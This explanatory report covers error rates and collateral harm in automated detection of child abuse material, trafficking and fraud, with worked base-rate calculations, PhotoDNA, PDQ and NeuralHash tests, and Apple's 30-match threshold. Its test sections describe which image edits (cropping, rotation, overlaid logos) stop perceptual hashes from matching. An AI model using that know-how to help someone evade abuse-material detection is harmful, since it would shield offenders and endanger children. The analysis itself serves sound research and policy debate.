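# False positives and collateral harm in automated detection of exploitation

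## How automated detection works and what counts as an error

Automated detection of exploitation uses software to search images, messages, advertisements and personal records for signs of child sexual abuse, human trafficking or fraud. Online platforms do most of the searching for abuse material. Police and analysts search escort advertisements for trafficking, and government agencies and banks score claims and payments for fraud. A flag is the software's marking of something as suspect, before any person has looked at it. A flag becomes a report once someone passes it to the police or a clearing house.

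The numbers are largest for child sexual abuse material (CSAM). The US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), a nonprofit, runs the CyberTipline, which takes in reports and forwards them to police around the world. According to NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report*, it received 21.3 million reports that year, about 170,000 from members of the public and the rest from companies. Some of these reports lead police to children in danger. Others concern people who have done nothing wrong, or pictures that show nothing illegal. People who argue about how many such reports there are tend to call several quite different failures "false positives".

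### From scan to appeal

Platforms usually choose whether to scan photographs sent in private messages. Under the section of the U.S. Code headed *Reporting requirements of providers* (2022), a company must report child sexual exploitation once it has "actual knowledge" of it. Coffren (2025), testifying to the Senate for NCMEC, pointed out that companies do not have to look for it. Providers in the European Union also scanned by choice in 2023 and 2024, under a temporary exemption from privacy law that the European Commission reviewed in *On the implementation of Regulation (EU) 2021/1232* (2025). Wilde (2026) recounts in *Chat control proposes one law for two problems* that five rounds of negotiation over whether to make scanning compulsory in the EU had failed by September 2026.

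If the platform does scan, its software scores the photograph and flags it when the score passes a threshold that the provider sets. The provider also decides whether an employee then opens the file, and practice can differ within one company. Reviewers at Amazon Photos verify matches, according to Amazon's transparency figures for 2025, but when the company scanned web images for use in training AI models, it sent the reports first and had people check them afterwards.

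Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, removes abuse material regardless of why it was shared and may disable the account that posted it. Meta (2026) told Senator Charles Grassley, chair of the Senate Judiciary Committee, that for severe violations it also disables other accounts it links with high confidence to the same person and restricts the device from setting up new ones. Meta can take all of these steps before a police officer has seen the case.

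The report then goes to NCMEC, whose staff and systems sort it. A "referral" contains enough for police to work with, usually user details, the imagery and a possible location. An "informational" report contains too little, or concerns a viral image that companies have reported many times before. *Challenges in the Online Child Safety Ecosystem* (Grossman, Pfefferkorn and Shah, 2024) draws on interviews with 66 people at platforms, police agencies, civil society groups and NCMEC. It explains that NCMEC staff do not open a file that nobody at the platform has opened, because a US court has treated NCMEC as a government entity or agent, bound by the constitutional limits on searches. US courts disagree about whether police need a warrant to open such a file.

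In the United States, most domestic reports go to a regional Internet Crimes Against Children Task Force, which may close the report, investigate it or hand it to local police. Reports about users abroad go to police in their own countries. In the German state of North Rhine-Westphalia, specialised prosecutors decide whether to open a case. American police cannot easily complain about the quality of the reports they receive. Grossman and colleagues note that if police or NCMEC told a platform what to search for, a court might treat the platform as an agent of the government and throw out the evidence.

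A user who thinks the flag was wrong first appeals to the company that raised it. The complaints the European Commission counted for 2023 and 2024 were about removed content and suspended accounts, and the Commission had no record of anyone taking such a complaint to court.

Other kinds of detection involve fewer parties. An investigator who searches escort advertisements does the scanning, the review and the police work. In fraud detection, a single agency can score the claimant, stop the payment and hear the first appeal.

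### The four techniques

Software detects known abuse material by comparing uploads with a catalogue of hashes, which are short digital fingerprints of images and videos. NCMEC's analysts review an image or video at least three times before they add its hash to the list they share with companies. A cryptographic hash changes completely if a single pixel changes, so it finds only exact copies. A perceptual hash, such as Microsoft's widely used PhotoDNA, stays nearly the same when someone crops or resizes the picture, so the software flags any upload whose hash is close enough to one in the catalogue. It can flag an innocent picture if that picture was catalogued by mistake, or if its hash happens to be close to that of a catalogued abuse image.

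New material is not yet in any catalogue, so finding it takes a classifier, a model trained on labelled examples and then run on new files. Classifiers can also check text conversations for grooming (an adult's attempts to draw a child into sexual contact). They rate a conversation on several characteristics and combine the ratings into an estimated probability of grooming. Conversations that score above a set threshold go to a moderator.

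Indicator lists are cruder, and people can apply them with or without software. Trafficking investigators have long shared lists of features that supposedly distinguish ads for trafficked people from ads posted by independent sex workers. One such feature is a phone number with emojis between the digits, which makes it harder for software to collect. Lugo-Graulich and Meyer (2021), in *Law Enforcement Guide on Indicators of Sex Trafficking in Online Escort Ads*, describe these lists as anecdotal and little tested before their own study. The trafficking survivors they consulted stressed that nobody should infer trafficking from an ad alone.

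Fraud detection usually relies on risk scores built from personal records. A benefits office, for example, holds each claimant's income, household size, address history and past repayments. A model trained on earlier fraud cases uses these records to score each claimant, and the office investigates those with the highest scores. A claimant can score high without having sent or said anything suspicious, because the score reflects how closely her records resemble those of people caught before. Who was caught depends partly on whom investigators chose to investigate.

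### Measuring errors

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 conversations, 20 are grooming. A classifier flags 65 of the conversations. A careful, independent investigation later determines whether each of the 1,000 is grooming, and its findings are the ground truth.

| | Grooming (20) | Innocent (980) |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged (65) | 16 true positives | 49 false positives |
| Not flagged (935) | 4 false negatives | 931 true negatives |

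The false positive rate is the share of innocent conversations that get flagged (49 of 980, or 5%). Precision is the share of flagged conversations that are grooming (16 of 65, or about 25%). Recall is the share of grooming conversations that the system finds (16 of 20, or 80%). A company could truthfully advertise that this classifier leaves 95% of innocent conversations alone, even though about three in four of its flags are wrong. If the false positive rate and recall stay the same, precision falls as grooming gets rarer.

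Accuracy, the share of all items that the system sorts correctly, is the least helpful of these figures. Here it is 94.7%, but a program that flagged nothing would score 98%.

Raising the threshold reduces false positives but misses more real cases. Suppose a stricter setting flags 12 of the grooming conversations and 8 innocent ones. Precision rises to 60%, the false positive rate falls to 0.8%, and four more cases of grooming go unnoticed. Which setting is better depends on what happens after a flag. Wilde describes research classifiers that the North Rhine-Westphalia prosecutors' cybercrime unit tested for sorting seized devices. The researchers tuned them to miss as little as possible and accepted more false alarms. That choice is defensible when the device's owner is already under reasonable suspicion, but much harder to defend when scanning everybody's messages.

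Official documents confuse these measures. The European Commission writes that Thorn, a nonprofit that makes detection software, can set its CSAM classifier to 99% precision, "meaning a 0.1% false positive rate". That rate doesn't follow from the precision, and both figures can hold only if at least one scanned image in eleven is abuse material. Microsoft's worldwide scanning in 2024 identified roughly one item in 370,000. The Commission also gives an "accuracy rate" of 87% for grooming detection at Yubo, a social app, but this is the share of flags that moderators confirmed, which is precision. When the Commission compares companies' "error ratios", for Google it uses the share of flagged items that reviewers rejected, and for Meta the share of removed items that the company restored. Meta's figure therefore leaves out every mistake that nobody appealed.

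Some of these quantities may be impossible to measure. Wilde argues that no one can establish an error rate for detecting new material, because a test would need a representative sample of images that nobody has identified. This seems right for recall, since no one can count the abuse that everyone missed, but too strong for precision and the false positive rate. Reviewers can open the flagged files and count the wrong ones, which gives precision. Since nearly everything scanned is innocent, dividing the number of wrong flags by the total scanned gives a fair estimate of the false positive rate. But reviewers have to read many innocent people's messages, and it is hard for them to tell whether a flag is wrong when that depends on whether the person pictured is seventeen or nineteen.

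### Five meanings of "false positive"

The clearest error is a wrong match, where the software pairs an innocent file with a catalogued one. Amazon (2026) told Grassley that it had reported 1,098,047 possible instances of known CSAM in 2025 from web data it was scanning for AI training, and that its own reviewers later found 99.60% of them to be false, which means precision was 0.4%. It retracted those reports. Pfefferkorn writes in *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* that a company spokesperson said Amazon had deliberately used an over-inclusive threshold, and that NCMEC could hardly have spotted the problem because the reports contained neither the files nor their hashes. The false positive rate was still below 0.1%, because Amazon had scanned billions of items.

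A labeling error occurs when a person or classifier puts a file in the wrong category. NCMEC complained that TikTok routinely reported content unrelated to child exploitation, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases New and Disturbing Information on Online Child Exploitation* (2026). The Washington Times (2026) reports that the material included adults and clothed children. TikTok has since cut such reports significantly, according to the committee's *Grassley's Big Tech Investigation Yields Child Safety Results*.

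Labels can also stay in dispute. Meta uses a classifier to predict users' ages, and in exploitation investigations it reports some self-declared adults as likely children. NCMEC complained that the classifier produced false positives. Meta replied that it had used the classifier for years, but conceded that its reports had not explained the predictions well enough for police to obtain warrants or subpoenas. A flag is wrong if the user is actually an adult, but police who cannot get the user's records have no easy way to check.

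Some flagged material is lawful in the country whose police receive the report. Sweden told the European Commission that some of the reports it receives do not describe crimes under Swedish law. An American company may still have classified such a file correctly under American law or its own stricter rules. Meta, for instance, bans drawings and written descriptions that sexualise children, whether or not the child is real. Because the same flag can be correct under a company's rules and a false positive under Swedish law, a precision figure means little unless readers know which definition the reviewer applied.

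In other cases the file is illegal everywhere, but the suspect is the wrong person. Wilde, citing Markus Hartmann, reports that prosecutors in North Rhine-Westphalia declined to open about 2,300 investigations in 2024 after finding that the people referred to them had done nothing wrong. Hartmann, who heads their unit, said others had hijacked these people's accounts to post abuse material. A better hash or a second moderator would not have helped, because the images were CSAM. A prosecutor had to read each referral before dropping it.

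The last usage covers reports that contain too little information to act on. In 2025, more than a tenth of the industry's reports did not contain enough for NCMEC to determine where the offence took place. Such reports may still be true. Over 90% of the reports first sent by X.AI, the company behind the chatbot Grok, were unusable because they lacked user information. After NCMEC complained, X.AI resubmitted all of them with fuller details, though the flagged content was unchanged. Police also close reports that are both true and complete, such as reports of the joke memes that Grossman and colleagues describe, which meet the legal definition of CSAM but show a child who no longer needs rescue.

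For this reason, *Putting the Count Back Into Accountability* (2024), a study of CyberTipline statistics, distinguishes between incidents that are illegal, detected, reported and uniquely actionable. Treating every case that police drop as a false positive merges all five meanings of the term and also counts duplicates and low-priority cases. The opposite mistake is to quote PhotoDNA's estimated error rate of at most one in 50 billion as if it covered errors other than wrong matches.

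### Harm from a correct flag

Collateral harm is harm that detection does to people who have not committed the exploitation the system exists to find. An error exposed the owners of the hijacked accounts in Germany to this harm, but it can also happen when every step works as designed.

Whether a flag counts as a false positive depends on what the system was meant to detect. Suppose a platform's classifier flags an online advertisement by an adult who sells sex independently, a moderator agrees, and the company closes her account and informs the police. The flag is a true positive if the system was meant to detect commercial sex, but a false positive if it was meant to detect trafficking. The consequences for her are much the same, but only the false positive counts toward an error rate. Sex workers who were not trafficked raised this worry with Lugo-Graulich and Meyer. They feared that police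 would use a guide to trafficking indicators to target consensual sex work, where arrest, or the threat of it, is already frequent. The same person may also be under a trafficker's control at one time and work independently at another.

Better software does not remove this kind of harm. A classifier with higher recall for commercial sex would find more people in her position.

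## What probability theory says about searching for rare crimes

Microsoft processed 9.6 billion items worldwide in 2024 and identified just over 26,000 of them as CSAM, according to the European Commission. When abuse material is that rare, the reliability of a flag depends mostly on how often the software wrongly flags innocent items. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability given new evidence, gives the size of this effect.

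### From error rates to precision

Pick a scanned item at random. The chance that it is abuse material and that the software flags it is the base rate times the recall. The chance that it is innocent and that the software flags it anyway is the share of innocent items times the false positive rate. Precision is the correct flags divided by all flags:

precision = (base rate × recall) ÷ (base rate × recall + (1 − base rate) × false positive rate)

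The same rule is easier to use as odds:

odds that a flag is right = odds that a random item is abuse material × (recall ÷ false positive rate)

A detector that already finds half of the abuse material can at most double these odds by finding the rest, whereas reducing its false positive rate can raise them without limit.

Suppose, for simplicity, that Microsoft's 26,000 items were all the abuse material among its 9.6 billion items, and that a detector finds every one.

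| False positive rate | Innocent items flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9.6 million | 0.3% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 96,000 | 21% |
| 1 in a million | 9,600 | 73% |
| 2.7 in 100 million | about 260 | 99% |

The 26,000 is a lower bound, since nobody counted what Microsoft missed. Precision would be higher if the stream contained more abuse material, but even if Microsoft had missed nine items out of ten, a detector with a 0.1% false positive rate would have a precision of only 2.6%. For half of its flags to be correct, the stream would have to contain about 370 times as much abuse material as Microsoft identified.

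The Commission's figures of 99% precision and a 0.1% false positive rate can both hold only where at least about one scanned image in eleven is abuse material, because a detector with that false positive rate multiplies the starting odds by at most 1,000. Test sets can easily meet that condition. If half the test images are abuse material, even a detector that wrongly flags 1% of the innocent ones scores about 99% precision. On Microsoft's stream, only about one in 3,700 of that detector's flags would be correct.

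Critics of scanning have made the opposite mistake. In an internal paper from 2022, the Commission assumed 10% false positives, which it calculated as 10% of about a million correct detections. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, replied in 2023 that the false alarms would be 10% of all private messages processed, or a billion a day. If the 10% was the share of flags that reviewers reject, the Commission's calculation was roughly right. There would be a billion false alarms a day only if the software flagged one innocent message in ten, and no company would use such software.

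### Where the PhotoDNA figures come from

The false positive rates cited for detecting known material are so low that the base rate hardly seems to matter. The Commission writes that PhotoDNA's rate is "estimated, on the basis of testing" at no more than 1 in 50 billion. It cites *Fostering a Healthier Internet to Protect Consumers* (Farid, 2019), testimony to a US House committee by Hany Farid, the computer scientist who developed PhotoDNA with Microsoft. Farid gave an "expected error rate of approximately 1 in 50 billion", but he described no test and did not specify whether he meant 50 billion images or 50 billion comparisons.

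The number comes from a list of requirements that Microsoft, NCMEC and Farid drew up in 2008, before PhotoDNA existed. *Breaking Widely Deployed Perceptual Hash Functions* (Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel, 2026) quotes the list, which included a requirement that the technology misclassify an image no more than once in 50 billion. This design target was then described as an expected rate in the testimony and as a tested rate in the Commission's report. There may be an unpublished test behind it, but Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel found no published method.

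An interviewer on the SafeToNet Foundation's *Safeguarding Podcast* (2021) put these requirements to Farid and called them "set up to fail". Farid agreed, saying that the technology of the time could not meet even one of them and still could not in 2021. He added that the companies had been trying to solve the wrong problem. PhotoDNA solves a narrower one, finding copies of pictures that someone has already identified, so his answer was not an admission that PhotoDNA falls short.

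Other figures have even less evidence to support them. The International Centre for Missing & Exploited Children (ICMEC) has given the likelihood of a false positive as 1 in 10 billion. Steinebach (2024), in *Robustness and Collision-Resistance of PhotoDNA*, traces "less than 1 in 1 trillion" to a study by NCMEC and suspects that it mixes measurement with mathematical assumptions. Wilde also found no published method for it.

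The missing unit makes an enormous difference. The software compares each upload with a whole list, and Ofcom's *Overview of Perceptual Hashing Technology* (2022) explains that an image counts as a match if any hash on the list lies within the threshold. A longer list therefore gives an innocent picture more chances to match. NCMEC has shared over nine million hashes, according to Wilde. If the quoted rates are per comparison, the rate per image is up to nine million times higher. For Microsoft's 9.6 billion items that would mean:

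| Quoted rate | False flags in a year, if per image | False flags in a year, if per comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 billion | 1 | 8.6 million |
| 1 in 50 billion | 0.2 | 1.7 million |
| 1 in a trillion | 0.01 | 86,000 |

The last column is a worst case because such totals can include video and cryptographic hashes as well as image hashes, as Steinebach notes about a similar count.

The 2008 requirement is worded as a rate per image. Farid also seems to have meant images in his testimony, since he compared the figure with the 91% accuracy of a Facebook system that told broccoli from marijuana and said AI would have to improve "by nine orders of magnitude". But hardly anyone could have measured such a rate per image. A tester who sees no errors in a given number of trials can conclude, with 95% confidence, only that the error rate is below about three divided by that number. To support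 1 in 50 billion, the tester would need to scan 150 billion innocent images without a false match, which would take more than 15 years at Microsoft's 2024 volume. It is much easier to obtain that many comparisons, because comparing some 550,000 photographs with one another produces 150 billion pairs.

If there was a test, it probably counted comparisons. Data from Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel fit this reading. At a strict threshold, they found one false match among about 200,000 photographs of faces, or one in 20 billion pairs. The rate per pair is close to Farid's figure, while the rate per image is far higher. But a single match is weak evidence, and faces may be harder to tell apart than other pictures.

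Neither column shows what happens in practice. Google's reviewers rejected only 10 of 1,834 hash matches in 2024, which would be hard to explain if hash matching produced millions of false flags. The figure of 1 in 50 billion still doesn't establish how often hash matching is wrong, because nobody has shown that it applies to images.

### Choosing a threshold

A threshold implies a judgement about costs. Call the harm of missing an abuse image M and the harm of flagging an innocent one F. If an item has probability p of being abuse material, ignoring it costs p × M on average and flagging it costs (1 − p) × F. Flagging is the better choice when

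p > F ÷ (F + M)

Someone who thinks a miss is a thousand times as bad as a false alarm should flag anything with more than about one chance in a thousand of being abuse material.

This threshold can be stricter than it sounds, because p already includes the base rate. In a stream like Microsoft's, an item reaches one chance in a thousand only if its score is about 370 times as likely to come from an abuse image as from an innocent one. On a seized laptop where one picture in ten is abuse material, the same weighing of harms means that nearly every picture passes before any software has scored it, so the examiner might as well look at them all.

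F, the harm from a false flag, depends on what happens next. It is small if a moderator looks at the picture and dismisses the flag, and large if the company closes the account and tells the police. A company could sensibly use a low threshold for sending items to a reviewer and a much higher one for reporting them without review. Amazon did the reverse with its AI training data, which makes sense only if a false report does almost no harm.

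M also varies. Missing another copy of a picture that police have already seen many times does less harm than missing the only picture of a child whose abuse is continuing. This is a reason to set a lower threshold for new material, where detectors make the most mistakes.

Specialists who do similar work disagree about how many false positives are acceptable. Earlier research cited in *phaser perceptual hashing algorithms evaluation and results* suggests that in forensic work a false positive rate of 1% is excessive, while missing 1% may be acceptable. Wilde reports that the prosecutors' unit in North Rhine-Westphalia accepted false positive rates of 5 to 7% from its research classifiers for seized material. The formula can't settle which of them is right, but anyone who uses it to set a threshold has to reveal how many innocent people they would flag to catch one more image.

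### Second checks and Apple's thirty matches

Adding a second detector can reduce false positives more than improving the first. Suppose two detectors each wrongly flag 0.1% of innocent items, and the system acts only when both flag the same item. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will wrongly flag one innocent item in a million. On Microsoft's stream, this cuts the false flags from 9.6 million to 9,600. But recall falls, because two detectors that each find 90% of the abuse material both flag only 81% of it.

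In August 2021, Apple published a proposal to apply this reasoning to whole accounts. An iPhone would compute a perceptual hash, called NeuralHash, for each photograph being uploaded to iCloud, Apple's online storage, and compare it with a list of known CSAM. Apple could decrypt the matching pictures only after an account had passed a set number of matches. A separate system on Apple's servers would then check the pictures again, and a person would review them before Apple reported anyone.

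Apple set the threshold for flagging an account at 30 matches. Educated Guesswork's *More on Apple's Client-side CSAM Scanning* explains how the company chose it. Apple had measured three false matches in 100 million photographs, but to be cautious it assumed a rate of one in a million and a photo library larger than any customer's. It then calculated the threshold that would keep the chance of wrongly flagging an account to one in a trillion. That chance is per account per year, so it is not comparable with the one in a trillion quoted for PhotoDNA.

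Requiring several matches makes false alarms much rarer because the small probabilities multiply. At one false match per million photographs, the owner of 10,000 innocent pictures has a 1% chance of at least one false match, about a 1 in 20,000 chance of two or more, and about a 1 in 6 million chance of three or more. A threshold of thirty matches is far higher than needed to protect such a person. With that threshold, Apple's one-in-a-trillion promise would hold for libraries of up to about 5.7 million photographs. ITPro's *Apple shifts stance on CSAM scanning following widespread criticism* reports that Apple spoke of a "drastic safety margin". The same threshold would also let someone with 29 catalogued abuse images go unnoticed.

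Outsiders could check part of this. Brad Dwyer, in Roboflow's *neuralhash collisions* (2021), compared 1.43 million pictures from ImageNet, a public research collection, and found two pairs of plainly different images with identical hashes, one of them a nail and a ski. That is two false matches in about a trillion distinct pairs (Dwyer's own figure of two trillion counts each pair twice). Dwyer could not find the length of Apple's list, which determines whether this result agrees with Apple's measurement. With about 15,000 hashes, the two would agree. With nine million, one innocent photograph in 57,000 would match, and Apple's promise would hold only up to about 330,000 photographs. Few people own that many, so the promise would have held for nearly everyone despite a large error in the design's main assumption. According to EDRi, Apple put the plan on hold after protests from security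 experts and abandoned it in December 2022.

### Errors that come together

Multiplying these probabilities assumes that one error does not make another more likely, but people often take several photographs of the same scene. In a set of 160,000 test photographs, Steinebach found that some of the closest hashes belonged to different shots of one scene, such as giraffes that had moved their heads between frames. The threshold he recommends would have kept these apart, but a looser one would have matched them. If one holiday snapshot resembles a catalogued picture, the next twenty frames may resemble it too. Apple's formula would give that run of matches a probability close to zero.

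An average false positive rate can also hide the people most at risk. Open Privacy's *ftpsi parameters* objected that the public knew almost nothing about Apple's test photographs, and that NeuralHash might not work equally well on all images. The worry was fair, since Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel later found false matches among faces but none among pictures without people. Someone who mostly photographs faces therefore has a different false positive rate from someone who photographs landscapes.

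A mistake in the catalogue is worse than a chance match, because the software will flag everyone who shares that picture. The rate of chance matches doesn't affect these errors, and a second hash function won't catch them, because the upload really is a copy of the listed image. EDRi points out that only 41% of what PhotoDNA flagged on LinkedIn in 2021 was illegal in the EU.

Correlated mistakes can also make a second classifier far less useful. In the earlier example, two detectors with unrelated mistakes left 9,600 false flags. If the second repeats a tenth of the first one's mistakes, 960,000 false flags remain and precision drops from 73% to under 3%. Two classifiers trained on similar pictures may well share mistakes. Those tested in North Rhine-Westphalia flagged flowers, and Wilde attributes this to the classifiers learning patterns that merely tend to accompany abuse images in the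 training data.

### Narrower searches and human review

The base rate depends on whom the system searches. Take a classifier with 95% recall and a false positive rate of 6%, which is in the range that Wilde reports for seized material. On a device where one picture in ten is abuse material, about 64% of its flags would be correct. On Microsoft's stream, the same classifier would wrongly flag 576 million items, and only about one in 23,000 flags would be correct. This argument against scanning everybody therefore doesn't apply to using the same software on a suspect's laptop, because the evidence that led police to seize the laptop already makes it much more likely to contain abuse material.

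A coalition of child-protection groups, the European Child Sexual Abuse Legislation Advocacy Group, argues that a flag on new material only starts a review, first by the provider's staff and then by analysts at NCMEC or a future EU centre. The coalition thinks it "highly unlikely" that both would misread an image. Low precision is tolerable when the second check is quick and reliable, and doctors use screening tests on the same principle. But reviewing an image does not protect the owner of a hijacked account. Some mistakes also get through review. Irish police judged that 471 of the 4,192 referrals they received from NCMEC in 2020 were not abuse material.

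Reviewing false flags may be less of an obstacle than opponents suggest. At 30 seconds a picture, about 50 full-time reviewers could clear 9.6 million false flags in a year, which Microsoft could afford. Messages take longer to review than pictures. EDRi, drawing on work by the security researcher Ross Anderson, calculates that a false positive rate of 0.001% would produce 100,000 false alarms a day in the EU, where 10 billion messages are sent and received daily. It notes that Britain's National Crime Agency needs 200 staff to triage 100,000 alerts a year. At that pace the EU would need 73,000 people. If a moderator could dismiss an innocent conversation in two minutes, about 700 would be enough. Which estimate is closer depends on how fast a moderator can tell flirting from grooming, and EDRi is right that this often requires earlier messages and context.

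Those 50 reviewers would spend the year looking at 9.6 million private pictures belonging to people who had done nothing wrong. This loss of privacy is harder to reduce than the expense, because faster reviewers would save money but still open the same number of pictures.

### Material that nobody has catalogued

Every calculation so far assumes known error rates. Wilde argues that for new material nobody can establish these rates beforehand, even in principle. Matching images against a catalogue is a lookup, she writes, and testers can check the results because they know what is on the list. They have no such list for images that nobody has identified. She compares the problem to that of unseen species, which the statistician I. J. Good wrote about in 1953, building on wartime work with Alan Turing. A sample of animals can show roughly what share of the population belongs to unrecorded species,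 but not which animals those are. Even this estimate assumes that the population stays the same, whereas offenders change their behaviour to avoid detection. The Commission's proposed law nonetheless calls for regular error tests on representative samples.

Her argument is strongest for recall. Suppose one unflagged image in 370,000 is abuse material. To find 100 missed images by random sampling, reviewers would have to open about 37 million private pictures that the software had not flagged. A developer could instead train a classifier on material catalogued up to last year and test it on what police have seized since. That would measure recall for the kind of material police find, which may differ a good deal from the material they miss.

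Measuring the false positive rate takes only innocent pictures, which volunteers could supply before any law came into force. To show that a classifier wrongly flags fewer than 3 in 100 million innocent pictures, testers would need to run it on about 100 million of them without a single error. Apple's test was about that size. But volunteers would probably withhold their most private pictures, such as nudes or children in the bath, and a classifier is most likely to get these wrong. The measured rate would therefore probably be too low.

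Once a system is running, reviewers can estimate its precision to within about three percentage points by checking 1,000 randomly chosen flags. Wilde is right that legislators must decide before scanning begins, and so before they can have this estimate. A trial on one service would not establish the precision on others, since precision changes with the base rate. But Wilde goes too far in claiming that an error rate for new material is not well defined. Apart from some disputed cases, each image either is abuse material or is not, so the rate exists whether or not anyone can measure it.

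Wilde's practical proposal does not depend on the stronger claim. She would allow an order to scan for new material only if someone had first registered a plan for testing it that set out who would establish the ground truth, by what method, against what baseline and on what schedule. The plan could include checking a random sample of flags or running a test on volunteers' photographs. To measure recall, a provider would have to propose something better than opening millions of innocent people's pictures. If the validation problem remained unsolved, she would not allow the order.

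## Laboratory tests of child abuse image and grooming detectors

The calculations so far took error rates as given. Researchers estimate those rates by running a detector over files whose contents they already know and counting its mistakes. Possessing abuse material is a crime, so most researchers outside the police have to use substitutes, such as celebrity portraits or photographs from Flickr.

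### How a perceptual hash works

The steps are easiest to follow in PDQ, because Facebook published its code in 2019. The software shrinks a picture and uses the discrete cosine transform to describe it as a mixture of wave patterns, from broad areas of light and dark to fine texture. It keeps 256 of the broadest patterns and turns each into one bit of a 256-bit hash, using a 1 if the pattern is stronger than the median and a 0 if it is weaker. To compare two pictures, the software counts the bits that differ between their hashes. *PDQ & TMK + PDQF* (Dalins, Wilson and Boudry, 2019) reports that Facebook considers a difference of 30 bits or fewer a confident match.

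PhotoDNA works with edges instead of waves. Microsoft has never published the algorithm, but Steinebach has pieced together its likely steps. The software converts the picture to greyscale and shrinks it to 26 by 26 pixels, so that each remaining pixel blends about 18,000 pixels of a 12-megapixel photograph. It divides the result into 36 overlapping squares and separately adds up the rises and falls in brightness across and down each one. This produces a hash of 144 numbers between 0 and 255. The usual distance between two hashes is the square root of the summed squared differences. For example, if each number differs by 12.5, the distance is 150.

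Apple's NeuralHash uses a neural network to extract a picture's features and converts them into a 96-bit hash. In *Beyond Hamming Distance*, McKeown (2025) pasted the same image into one corner of 20,000 photographs to see which parts of the hash it affected. The affected bits formed a regular grid in PDQ but looked like noise in NeuralHash, which makes it harder to predict which pictures NeuralHash will confuse.

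Compressing or resizing a picture mostly alters its fine detail, so a hash that leaves out fine detail barely changes. For the same reason, two unrelated pictures can have similar hashes if their light and dark areas fall in roughly the same places. *MONET* (2026), which describes a large image collection for text-to-image models, gives examples from removing duplicates with pHash, the 64-bit forerunner of PDQ. Some groups of unrelated pictures had hashes only one bit apart because they shared colours and a rough layout.

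Such matches rarely happen by chance. *Hamming Distributions of Popular Perceptual Hashing Techniques* (McKeown and Buchanan, 2022) compared about 50 million random pairs of Flickr photographs. The PDQ hashes differed on average in 128 of their 256 bits, as they would if each bit were random. Random bits would practically never produce two hashes within 30 bits of each other, yet the closest pair differed by only 10. That pair may have been two versions of one photograph, since the study had removed only exact duplicates. Adding the same black border to every picture reduced the average difference between the pHash values of unrelated pictures from 31 bits to 27. Identical frames on screenshots and memes could have a similar effect.

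### PhotoDNA at different thresholds

Steinebach deliberately chose a difficult test set of 2,000 photographs of a group of cheerleaders in similar poses. He compared the pictures with one another to find false matches, and with altered copies of each picture to find misses. Some of the altered copies were cropped, which removed nine rows and nine columns of pixels from pictures 400 pixels long.

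| Distance threshold | Heavily compressed copies found | Cropped copies found | Pictures with a false match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 98.7% | 16.5% | 0% |
| 175 | 99.6% | 56.0% | 0% |
| 200 | 99.8% | 85.5% | 0% |
| 225 | 99.9% | 96.2% | 0.3% |
| 300 | 100% | 99.9% | 0.6% |

Steinebach recommends a threshold between 150 and 175, which finds nearly all compressed copies without a false match in this set. But a threshold of 150 misses five out of six copies that have had a thin strip trimmed from two sides. A threshold of 200 finds most of these, and false matches appear only at 225. He warns, however, that real systems compare far more pictures with longer lists, and may need a threshold below the range he recommends.

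These figures depend heavily on the test pictures. Steinebach also cropped 40,000 photographs from a more varied public collection by the same number of pixels. At a threshold of 175, PhotoDNA missed 5% of these copies, compared with 44% of the cropped cheerleader pictures. Most of the photographs in the second collection were 640 pixels long, so the same crop removed a smaller share of each.

Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel tested the same thresholds on 202,599 celebrity portraits and found that the recommended range was not safe for faces. At a threshold of 150 there was one false match, with a distance of 144, and at 175 there were 32. They also found far more misses than Steinebach had. At 150, PhotoDNA missed 24% of the pictures it should have matched, and at 175 it missed 18%.

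Much of this disagreement about misses probably comes from different definitions of what should match. Steinebach's copies were altered versions of one file, and matches between successive shots were treated as collisions. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel also expected separate photographs of someone in nearly the same pose to match. Failing to match two such photographs could therefore count as a miss for Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel, while matching them could count as a false positive for Steinebach. In practice, a match with the next frame of a catalogued abuse series would usually be correct, unless that frame came from a harmless part of the same shoot.

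Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel report false positive rates of 0.001% at 150 and 0.03% at 175, and project a rate of 16% at 175 for a collection of 100 million portraits. These rates are the share of pictures that match any other picture in the same collection, so they rise as the collection grows. They do not measure how often an innocent upload matches a list of abuse images.

The rate per pair is more useful. At a threshold of 175, about one pair of portraits in 600 million matched falsely. If a catalogue held nine million portraits of this kind, about 1.5% of innocent portraits would match something in it. Google's reviewers reject far fewer matches than this rate implies, so either real catalogues are much more varied or Google matches more strictly. The study does show that a threshold with no errors on one set of photographs can produce errors on another.

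### PDQ and NeuralHash

Because Dalins and Boudry work for the Australian Federal Police, they and Wilson, of Monash University, could test PDQ on 225,887 images of real abuse material from ten investigations. They altered each image and checked whether it still matched the original at Facebook's threshold of 30. PDQ matched 99.96% of images after a change of file format, but failed to match just over half of those with a large, opaque logo in one corner. Cropping away 5% of an image, or turning it by more than about 5 degrees, usually prevented a match.

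An investigator can compute extra hashes for rotated versions of each picture. In the Australian test, however, the closest of these hashes differed from a cropped copy's hash by about 57 bits on average. Catching such copies would take a threshold near 60, which Dalins and colleagues warn would produce more false positives.

Ordinary PDQ comparison barely distinguishes mirrored copies from unrelated pictures. McKeown found a simpler remedy that changes how the software compares the hashes, not the hashes themselves, by treating odd and even rows and columns separately. This separated mirrored copies from unrelated pictures almost perfectly. It also made unrelated pictures look slightly more alike, lowering their average distance from 0.5 to about 0.45 on a scale from 0 to 1, so anyone who adopted the method would have to choose a new threshold and test it again.

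McKeown and Buchanan's coin-toss pattern suggests that PDQ rarely confuses ordinary photographs, although they measured distances between hashes and did not count false matches at a 30-bit threshold. Other designs did much worse. ColourHash, which compares only colours, produced three hashes that were each shared by more than 20,000 photographs.

The most realistic test for false positives is Apple's test of its own detector, NeuralHash. Apple (2021), which used the test to set its thirty-match threshold, ran it with hashes made from NCMEC's actual collection and had people check the matches. Apple also tested about 500,000 pornographic images of adults, which might seem more likely to resemble abuse material, and found no false matches. This is reassuring, but finding none in that many images only shows, with 95% confidence, that the false-match rate is below 6 in a million. That limit is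 200 times the rate Apple measured on ordinary photographs and six times the rate it assumed as a precaution, so the test cannot show that nude pictures are as unlikely to be falsely matched as ordinary photographs.

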